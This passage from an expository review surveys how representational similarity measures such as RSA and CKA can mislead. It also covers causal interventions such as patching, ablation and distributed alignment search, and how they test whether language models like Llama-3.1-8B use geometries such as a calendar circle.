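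*Removing the top components* is useful when they reflect something irrelevant, such as position. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) instead drops the five coordinates with the highest variance before computing CKA on language models. But the deleted directions may be part of the structure being tested. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the top component was the easy feature, which the network used. It is also hard to choose how many components to remove. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, following a common rule of one per hundred dimensions, but removing only one worked better in RoBERTa's last layer, and no number helped much in GPT-2's. Researchers should choose the number in advance and report the score with and without the removal.

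*Projecting onto a task subspace* keeps only the directions that matter for a task. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the final layer has two outputs, so at most two directions of the last hidden layer can affect the answers. A language model has thousands of outputs, and later layers use its activations in many ways, so the experimenter usually has to find the subspace with a probe. The experimenter must then know which features to look for and, as with any fitted projection, test on held-out conditions.

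*Neighbourhood measures* solve the problem of distant points. In Davari and colleagues' tests, moving one of two clusters away from the other had no effect on CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends almost entirely on close neighbours. But such a measure captures little of the overall arrangement, which is often what a theory predicts. It also doesn't solve the problem of unequal variances. In the four-object example, each object's nearest neighbour has the same colour but the other shape, so the colour theory predicts every nearest neighbour correctly and the shape theory predicts none.

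*Reporting the match for each component* leaves the activations unchanged. Cloos and colleagues did this by calculating how well one dataset predicts each principal component of the other. In the colour and shape example, the theory with both features would perfectly match both components, one with 90% of the variance and the other with 10%. This shows that the theory has the right features but the wrong strengths, which the single score of 0.781 does not show. The drawback is that there are more results to test, and each needs its own chance level. Components with equal variances also have no fixed directions, so they should be reported together, as with the two dimensions of a circle.

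### Whether variance should count

Unequal variances are arguably part of the geometry, so a score ought to reflect them. Kornblith and colleagues made this case against similarity indices that stay the same under any invertible linear map. *Representation biases* acknowledges that differences in variance have real consequences. Reversing the network's answer about an easy feature takes a larger shift in the activations than reversing its answer about a hard one. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A score that ignored variance altogether would also give noise the same weight as any feature.

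Whether a low score counts against a theory depends on what the theory predicts about variance. The calendar circle requires its two coordinates to have equal variance. If a network gives them variances of 9 and 1, the months lie on an ellipse three times as long as it is wide, and the CKA of 0.781 correctly reflects this departure from a circle. But a theory that a network represents both colour and shape usually doesn't specify how strongly the network represents each, so a test that assumes equal strengths penalises the theory for an assumption that isn't part of it.

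For such a theory, the weights of the two features should be free, as in the weighted combinations used to compare candidate geometries. The best weights here are 9 and 1, which raise the score of the theory with both features to 1. The theory with colour alone still scores 0.994, and noise could easily hide such a small difference. A more direct test is to compare only objects of the same colour. These differ only in shape, so colour, which has nine times the variance of shape, no longer affects the score.

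## High scores between systems that compute differently

Researchers sometimes treat a high RSA score as evidence that two systems work alike. The argument makes three claims:

1. The systems' dissimilarity matrices match.
2. The systems therefore distinguish the conditions by the same properties.
3. They therefore compute those properties in the same way.

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study that found a match between object-recognition networks and human brain recordings. In that study, Cichy and colleagues concluded that the brain's hierarchy of visual representations results from the demands of categorising objects.

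Even if the matrices match, the second claim doesn't follow. Suppose one system responds only to an object's gloss and another only to its shape. If the test includes balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will place balloons close to light bulbs and far from dogs. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either, because the units of a network can divide the same work in many ways.

### The mimic and modulation effects

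Dujmović and colleagues began with two systems whose functions they knew. Each takes a point with two coordinates as input. The similarity between two inputs is a radial-basis (Gaussian) kernel in one system and cosine similarity in the other.

The radial-basis kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs and corresponds to mapping them into an infinite-dimensional space. The cosine kernel depends only on the angle between the inputs at the origin and corresponds to mapping them onto a circle.

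The researchers compared the two kernel matrices on two sets of stimuli. Each set had two clusters of 50 points.

| Cluster centres | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres | Correlation between the kernel matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 | High |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 | Low |

The centres are equally far apart in both sets, so the radial-basis system separates the clusters in both. The cosine system separates them only in the first set, because in the second, (1, 1) and (8, 8) lie in the same direction from the origin.

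Dujmović and colleagues call the high correlation in the first set a *mimic effect*, in which systems that transform their inputs by very different functions have similar geometries. They call the change between the two sets a *modulation effect*, in which the score for the same two systems depends on the stimuli.

### Networks that classify by a single pixel

The same effects occurred in image classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG-16, to sort photographs into ten categories. They trained other copies on photographs with one added pixel, whose position revealed the category. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the first network's distances between categories. In two other versions, this correlation was near zero or negative.

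The copies learned to rely on the pixel. They classified new images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was missing. The normally trained network did equally well with and without it.

On images with the pixel, the first version's RSA score with the normal network was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The other two versions scored much lower. Without the pixel, all the scores were low. The high score therefore came from the positions of the pixels, not from both networks having learned what aeroplanes or dogs look like.

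The researchers then compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. This set was too small for the networks to learn to use a single pixel, so the researchers added a 5 × 5 pixel patch to the networks' copies of the images. When the patch positions followed the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings, networks that relied on the patch matched those recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

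In these experiments, the researchers copied the geometry they were trying to match, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. Their last study, which addressed this objection, used 92 images from an earlier comparison of humans and monkeys, in six categories such as human faces, animal bodies and artificial objects. They placed the pixels by hand, without using any brain data. Pixels for animate categories were closer to one another than those for inanimate ones, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than those for bodies.

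Networks trained on these pixels matched human brain scans as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs. Random pixel positions gave significantly lower scores. This result is more worrying because many properties of real images follow a similar hierarchy. Cats, for example, are more like dogs than like ships in colour, texture and outline.

However, Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments with planted pixels cannot show that a natural confound explains any published result. A shorter version of their argument, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that such confounds probably exist in the datasets researchers use. Establishing that would require finding a particular confound, removing it and checking whether the score falls.

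### The same distances from differently organised units

Two networks can also distinguish the same things with differently organised units. Suppose a network with two units has the activation (1, 0) for the digit 0 and (0, 1) for the digit 1, so each unit responds to one digit. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both units respond to both digits. The distance between the two activations is 1.41 before and after the rotation.

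Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, studied this kind of difference by treating each unit, rather than each stimulus, as a point. A unit's coordinates are its responses to the stimuli, and they call the arrangement of these points the *encoding manifold*. In the retina, for example, cells form clusters that correspond to known cell types, while cells in the mouse's primary visual cortex form a continuum.

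The experiment used 40 small convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Half of them had an extra term in their training objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Both groups classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. The first four rows of the table give each group's similarity to normally trained networks.

| Measure | Normal training | Added clustering term |
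|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Overlap between the units that contribute to different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |

The differences are statistically significant in the last three rows but not in the first three. The similarity of encoding manifolds is computed from the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which does not require pairing the two networks' units. After training with the clustering term, units in the second convolutional layer that preferred the same digit were also more strongly connected to one another.

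The added term therefore changed how the networks divided up the work, and neither RSA nor CKA detected it. But the effect on behaviour was small, as accuracy on blurred digits differed by less than four percentage points and both groups got most of these digits wrong. The last row of the table relies on gradient-based estimates of each unit's contribution, not on experiments that changed the units. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that an encoding manifold identifies a network's circuits.

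They also found that, in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, RSA and CKA scores between a well-chosen 5% of the neurons and the full population were close to their maximum. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of what most of the units do.

### The same function with different distances

The argument also fails in reverse. As Solinsky and Pakhomov's example showed, two networks can compute the same function with different distances. *Not all solutions are created equal* works this out for networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinear step. For input x, the hidden activation is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels. But if X holds the inputs as columns, the Gram matrix of the hidden activations changes from

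XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to XᵀW₁ᵀQᵀQW₁X

These are always equal if Q is a rotation or reflection, but otherwise they usually differ. To show how much freedom this leaves, the researchers took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy and arranged its hidden activations into the shape of an elephant without changing its answers. They also trained a nonlinear network to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants while its predicted label for every training image stayed the same.

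Such solutions are possible, but training may not favour them. Among all the linear networks that solve a task, those with the smallest sum of squared weights share a single Gram matrix, which the training data determine. The paper proves that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs requires such a task-specific geometry, whereas robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is a constant plus

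(|W₁X|² + |W₂|²) / 2P

where P is the number of training inputs and |·|² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The most robust networks therefore have small hidden activations and small output weights. But minimising this quantity generally gives a different Gram matrix from minimising the squared weights. Even two networks that are both efficient and compute the same function can score below 1.

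#### Units that nothing reads

Nonlinear networks can change their geometry in other ways. For example, a network might place four states at the corners of a square and compute its answers from their two coordinates. The distances between the states then correlate at 1 with the steps around a ring and at 0.32 with the steps along a line. Adding a third unit that has the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four states and no outgoing connections leaves the answers the same, but it lowers the correlation with the ring to 0.34 and raises the correlation with the line to 1.00.

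*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) analyses such changes for networks with one hidden layer. It shows that a large class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. The Gram matrix is then the sum of an essential part, from features needed to produce the output, and an auxiliary part, from everything else.

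Suppose a network's units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and no input to the network is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. They also prove that a wide enough network can then compute any function of those inputs while its RSA correlation with any reference matrix whose entries are not all equal, including a predicted one, is arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For n conditions, n(n − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough, or 65 for the twelve months. A network could therefore answer every question about the calendar correctly and match either the calendar circle or a table of random numbers almost perfectly.

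This theorem shows which networks can exist but doesn't show which ones training produces. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can restore a unique geometry. Under the conditions Theiss and colleagues give, the auxiliary part then disappears, and each remaining feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Training methods that keep weights small may push networks in this direction, but a single RSA score cannot show how far a particular network has moved.

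#### Computing with encrypted data

In the most extreme case, the distances between a system's activations reveal nothing about what it computes. For example, a toy cipher for months numbers January to December from 0 to 11, adds a secret random key to each input, and subtracts 12 if the result is above 11. With a key of 9, June (5) becomes 2. To find the month three months later, a program can add 3 to the encrypted number and get 5. Subtracting the key gives −4, and adding 12 gives 8, which is September. Since every input has its own random key, the distances between the encrypted numbers contain no information about the calendar.

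This cipher allows only addition. *Homomorphic encryption* allows any calculation made up of additions and multiplications, and each step produces another encrypted result. Lampinen and colleagues note that this encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical constraints may lead brains and neural networks to use simpler, more similar formats. Similarity scores between systems may also be high because easy features dominate them.

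### What RSA is meant to measure

Many of these results challenge the inference from a high score to a shared computation, not RSA itself. RSA is meant to compare systems whose units do not correspond, so it ignores how information is spread over the units. The distances describe how easily a later stage could tell the conditions apart, which Harvey and colleagues made precise for CKA. Bertram and colleagues accept this use of the scores, and their two groups of networks recognised ordinary digits equally well.

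According to the philosophical view called *holism*, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system and need not match any particular property of the world. Two systems with the same pattern of similarities then have similar representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the modulation effect is a problem even on this view, because the similarity between two systems changes with the stimuli. They add that neuroscientists usually want to know which property a system responds to, such as whether it recognises objects by shape or by gloss.

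A better choice of stimuli can often answer that question. Adding matte balls and glossy boxes to the balloons and light bulbs would separate shape from gloss. Similarly, the networks trained on pixels scored much lower when the pixel positions no longer followed the categories. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such controlled experiments and a wider variety of test sets, but natural images have too many properties to control them all.

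### Must good solutions be alike?

*Contravariance Theory* offers the stronger defence that sufficiently hard tasks may leave little room for different solutions. It calls two networks *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map plus a shift converts one's activations into the other's without losing information. It calls them *strongly aligned* if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, up to a scale factor.

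The main theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a layer of ReLUs, the units in that layer that the task uses must match. A ReLU's output bends where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove or move this bend, so the bends must occur for the same inputs in both networks. The task uses a unit if some inputs fall on each side of its bend and the next layer uses its output. If the task cannot be solved with fewer than m such units and the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must match. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task needs 60, at least 60% of the units must match.

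A second theorem assumes weak alignment at the last layer compared. If the earlier layers contain no redundant units, strong alignment spreads backwards from layer to layer. Exceptions exist, but they have probability zero if the weights are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Approximate versions of both theorems allow for small errors.

Even strong alignment does not guarantee a high RSA score, because duplicated units change the distances. Like Theiss and colleagues, the paper therefore divides the Gram matrix into the core that the task requires and the remainder. The remainder can dominate the raw score, so two networks can be expected to match only after it is removed.

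It is unclear how well real networks meet these conditions. *Contravariance Theory* argues that language models' continued improvement as they grow suggests they use much of their extra capacity. Theiss and colleagues object that if networks grow along with the difficulty of their tasks, the number of possible solutions need not shrink. Training also doesn't choose weights at random, so it might favour the exceptions. The paper finds no reason to expect this but leaves the question open.

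For language models, the guarantee is also weaker in the residual stream, where researchers most often measure. The theory predicts only weak alignment there, which allows the dissimilarity matrices to differ, but strong alignment inside the attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer.

### When one side is a formal model

A calendar does not compute anything, so a match with it cannot show that a network works the same way. Contravariance theory does not apply either, because it compares two networks that solve the same task. The remaining question is whether the network distinguishes the conditions by the property that the model specifies.

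Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing measured matrices with theoretical ones, because the hypothesis is then explicit. When the other matrix comes from a brain, researchers may not know which properties produced it. Mimic effects can still occur with a formal model, however. Suppose that a network represents only the average temperature of each month, which follows a cosine with its minimum in January and maximum in July. The table gives the linear CKA between this representation and the calendar circle for three choices of months.

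| Months tested | CKA with the circle | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| All twelve | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| March, April, May, September, October, November | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The network does not represent the calendar as a cycle, since it places April and October at the same point. Yet its score on the months from January to July is almost perfect. The last set of months reveals the difference because it contains three pairs with the same temperature in different seasons, such as May and September.

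A high score on well-chosen months is therefore evidence that the network arranges them roughly as predicted for these inputs. If rival properties such as temperature predict different distances for the same months and score worse, the high score is also evidence that the network distinguishes the months by their place in the year, or by something closely tied to it. A low score is weaker evidence that the network lacks this information, because unused features or a stretched activation space can lower the score even when the information is present.

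Two networks could arrange the months in the same circle, with identical distances between them, and still answer questions about the calendar in different ways. Asked which month comes three months after June, one could move a quarter of the way round the circle, while the other could look up the answer in a memorised table of 144 entries, one for each month and each shift from 0 to 11. Telling them apart requires changing the activations and seeing how the answers change.

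## Testing whether the network uses the geometry

An intervention can distinguish a network that moves around the circle of months from one that uses a memorised table only if it targets a step at which the two methods predict different outputs. Replacing June's activation with July's, for example, should change the answer from September to October in both. A more basic question is whether the output depends on the geometry at all.

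### Information that the output does not read

A network can make a quantity easy to decode without passing it on. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit at position D is

⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula suggests that the network first computes Bᴰ and then N/Bᴰ. At the token for D, linear probes did recover both quantities, with an R² of 1.00 and 0.96. Regressions on N, B and D themselves reached only 0.25 and 0.50.

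Darade and Thorat then replaced the values that the output positions read from that token through attention with those from another prompt. If the output positions read N/Bᴰ there, values from a prompt with a different N or B should change the answer, but they never did. When the other prompt differed only in D, the answer switched to that prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The output positions therefore took only D from this token. The network might still compute N/Bᴰ elsewhere, but a search for a small set of sufficient attention routes found that N, B and D mostly reached the output positions separately.

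Two common interventions act on a subspace. Let the columns of P be perpendicular unit vectors that span it, let h be the current activation, h̄ the average activation, and h̃ the activation for another input:

ablation: h → h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

patching: h → h + PPᵀ(h̃ − h)

If the subspace contains the circle of months, ablation moves every month to the same point, and patching can move June to July's position. *Amnesic probing* ablates the directions that a probe has found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that this work showed a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the network's behaviour depends on the information the probe decodes.

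Neither intervention tests the shape itself, and neither did the noise that Tiblias and colleagues added to dates. Testing the shape requires moving activations along it or finding a step where rival shapes predict different answers.

### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such a step in Llama-3.1-8B. The model correctly answered 82% of questions such as "what month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to twelve months. Its activations at the input month's token arrange the months in a circle, so it might move six steps around the circle from August to February. It might instead treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February.

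To find where the calculation happens, they used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the subspace P by gradient descent so that patching within it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, swapping the input month or the offset at the final token succeeded more than 95% of the time. After that step, the success rate for swapping the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer succeeded almost every time. The model therefore combines the month and the offset in that step.

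Feucht and colleagues ran the decisive tests by patching activations between different tasks. When they patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. When they patched from a month question into an addition problem, the model output the sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where it oddly added 100, and it never output a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both have the answer March and would share a point on a calendar circle. The researchers had trained DAS on each task separately, so its training objective did not directly reward these results.

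The model does use circles for the addition, but not the calendar circle. For a period T, the sum n has the position

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

and the periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The sums 4 and 14 coincide on the circle of period 10 but are opposite each other on the circle of period 20. Moving activations to the positions for another sum shifted the answers towards the corresponding month, although the researchers had to enlarge the radii tenfold. They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that write to these circles. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

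This is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B does not add months by rotating around the calendar, but the calendar circle could still have some function. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle at the final token before layers 22 to 25, but they looked only within the first five principal components, so they could have missed a fainter one. They also did not study how the model converts 14 to February, which may involve the circle. They did not test other models or questions that count backwards.

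### Moving activations along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues intervened in the same model on similar questions, but at layer 28, after the calendar circle has appeared. They moved activations from one month's average to another's, either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. When they followed the curve, the most probable answer passed through the months in between in order. When they took the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent months, and the outputs were about three times as far from those the model normally produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* reports a similar contrast for steering the distribution a model predicts.

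Some of this success is expected, because the curve passes through the average activation for each month, and an activation typical of the answer May should make the model output May. Only the points between the averages test whether the model uses the geometry.

In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For months of the year, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. For people's ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. The late layers therefore seem to convert positions along the curve into answers. This fits with base-10 addition, because the model has already computed the sum ten layers earlier.

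### Four claims about a shape

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested four claims that studies of geometry often run together:

1. One can decode the concept from the activations.
2. The activations form a particular shape.
3. The shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one.
4. The output depends on the shape.

The experiments covered addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, always using activations at the final "=" token. The 108 concepts included the digits of each number, the carries and the digits of the answer. Testing each concept at five layers per model, with three ways of preprocessing the activations, gave 4,860 cases.

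The test of the first claim averaged the activations for each value of a concept and kept the directions along which the averages differed more than they did after shuffling. Without preprocessing, 89% of the cases passed. But in 78% to 91% of concept pairs, the two subspaces were more closely aligned than chance would predict, so decoding one concept may largely mean decoding the other.

#### Comparing shapes by their evidence

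Each candidate shape is a list of features φ(v) for a value v. A circle has cos(2πv/T) and sin(2πv/T), and a helix adds v itself. A *ribbon* is a helix whose radius changes with v, and a *torus* combines two circles with different periods. Kumar and colleagues model an activation's coordinates z within the decoded subspace as

z = Wᵀφ(v) + noise

where the weights W place the shape in the subspace. Instead of choosing the best weights, they average the probability of the data over all weights, in proportion to their prior probability p(W):

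evidence = ∫ p(data | W) p(W) dW

Extra features can improve a shape's best fit, but they also spread the prior over more arrangements that fit badly, so the comparison does not automatically favor complicated shapes. A shape is selected only if the data are at least e⁵ (about 150) times as probable under it as under a cubic curve.

The ribbon had the most evidence in 1,208 of 1,457 cases and the torus in 230. One of the two won all 338 comparisons with a clear winner. But W can stretch or flatten a shape, so these results are weak evidence about raw distances. The ribbon also has five features, while the cubic curve has three. With 8,000 problems and nine dimensions, two extra features lower the log evidence by roughly 80, far less than the median lead over the cubic curve of 10,866 in clear comparisons of the main concepts. Many shapes with five features might therefore beat the cubic curve.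 A curve with five features and no periodic part would be a stricter baseline.

#### Whose shape is it?

In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer comes from 3 × 7 = 21. Suppose a network represents only this product of the last digits. Answers that end in 1 come from products of 1, 21 or 81, so their average activation is a weighted mean of the averages for those three products. Any shape formed by the products can reappear when researchers sort the activations by the answer's last digit.

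Kumar and colleagues therefore listed related concepts in advance, removed their subspaces from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They call a shape *owned* if its lead in log evidence over the cubic curve grows after the removal, and *inherited* otherwise. Of the 1,330 cases with a verdict, 253 (19%) were owned. None of the 217 cases for carries and digits of the answer were owned.

The other 81% did not all lose their shape. The test counts a shape as inherited if its lead over the cubic curve shrinks at all, even if the lead remains large. For the last digit of a product, the arithmetic makes an inherited result likely, whatever the network has learned. The test can also wrongly count a shape as owned if the list of related concepts omits an important one.

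#### Does the output depend on it?

Finally, Kumar and colleagues ablated either the whole decoded subspace or only the directions that the shape occupies (at most five). Accuracy fell by an average of 12.6 percentage points when they ablated the whole subspace and 7.7 when they ablated only the shape's directions, which is 61% as much.

They ablated each shape's directions and, for comparison, random subspaces of equal dimension. They counted the output as dependent on the shape if the effects on the correct answer's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, differed by at least 0.5. The output depended on 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones, so knowing whether a shape is owned or inherited is almost no help in predicting whether the network uses it.

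Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. The low total partly reflects how strict the tests are. Only 419 cases met the highest standard for shape, and if the results for shape, ownership and use were independent, about 33 would pass all of them. One case that passed all four tests was the sum of the two tens digits in GPT-J at layer 20. Its ribbon's lead in log evidence grew from 29,580 to 55,758 when the researchers removed the subspaces for the separate digits, and ablating the ribbon's directions lowered accuracy by 35.5 percentage points.

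The random subspaces are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random five-dimensional subspace contains about 0.1% of the variance on average, so ablating it barely changes the activation. A better control would contain as much variance as the shape's directions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they did not move activations along the shapes. Their last test shows that the output depends on certain directions, but not that it depends on a ribbon.

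### Looking for belief states in ordinary text

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for the simplexes of belief states in Gemma-2-9B, where no known process predicts them. A sparse autoencoder splits the layer 20 activations into 16,384 features. The method groups features whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace, then fits a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. Every activation gets *barycentric coordinates*, weights on the corners that add up to 1. If the corners were hidden states, these weights could be the model's beliefs about them.

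A simplex can also fit because separate features cover different parts of it, which the paper calls a *tiling artefact*. Suppose one feature is active in first-person text, another in second-person text and a third in third-person text. The activations then gather at three points, and a triangle fits them well, but the model never represents a mixture such as 60% first person and 40% third person.

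To detect it, the paper predicts the log-probabilities of 50 possible next tokens, first from the barycentric coordinates and then from each feature alone. The coordinates should do better if they encode real mixtures. They did better in five of 13 groups, near the corners, in the interior or both, and in none of three control groups of randomly chosen features.

This test does not fully exclude tiling. In the example with three kinds of text, the coordinates distinguish all three, while a single feature distinguishes only one kind from the other two. The coordinates could therefore outperform a single feature even without any mixtures, and a fairer comparison would use all the group's features together. The test also has only three control groups. If five of the 16 groups passed for reasons unrelated to how they were formed, all five would be among the 13 real groups 29% of the time.

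Only one group of features had support from both prediction and intervention. Its six features seem to reflect grammatical person. When the experimenter pushed activations towards a corner, a second language model judged that the resulting text matched that corner's description 42% of the time. This was the highest score of any group, but the control groups scored between 15% and 36%. The group also passed the prediction test only near the corners, where mixtures matter least, and the judge could rarely recognise text from its second-person corner even without an intervention. The paper rightly calls its evidence preliminary.

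### How interventions can mislead

Patching can create activations that no real input would produce. If January is at (1, 0) on the calendar circle and April at (0, 1), taking the first coordinate from January and the second from April gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle and belongs to no month. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and finds unnatural activations with three common methods, including DAS. Such activations are harmless if they differ from normal ones only in ways that don't affect later layers. Otherwise, they may trigger a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

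Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching a subspace can do this. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two inputs, but nothing later reads it. The second affects the output but is always 0. Input A has the activation (1, 0) and input B has (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 gives

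(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. This makes the diagonal appear to carry the information that distinguishes A from B, even though replacing B's whole activation with A's gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

For this reason, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of patching a part of the activation with the effect of replacing the whole activation (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. This happens in the example, where patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and cancels the first effect.

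DAS often finds such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the activation along a single direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole input. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess.

A wrong mechanism is hard to recognise from the altered activation alone. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four language models. In a pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on these pathways when individual neurons showed unusual activity. Yet the distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying these successes. Limiting later neurons to their normal ranges revealed many of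 them, but was less reliable when the pathway used an unusual combination of individually normal values.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. But when Liu and Chen forced DAS to avoid the main subspace for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions relied on such neurons. How often this happens therefore depends on the model and on how the researcher chooses the subspace.

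A failed intervention can also be misleading. Ablation may have no effect because the network stores the same information elsewhere, and patching may fail because two tasks use the same geometry in different orientations. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares addition and subtraction with numbers in text and in images. Copying a number's subspace directly from one task to another reproduced 45.5% of the expected effect on average, but rotating and rescaling it first raised this to 91.4%.
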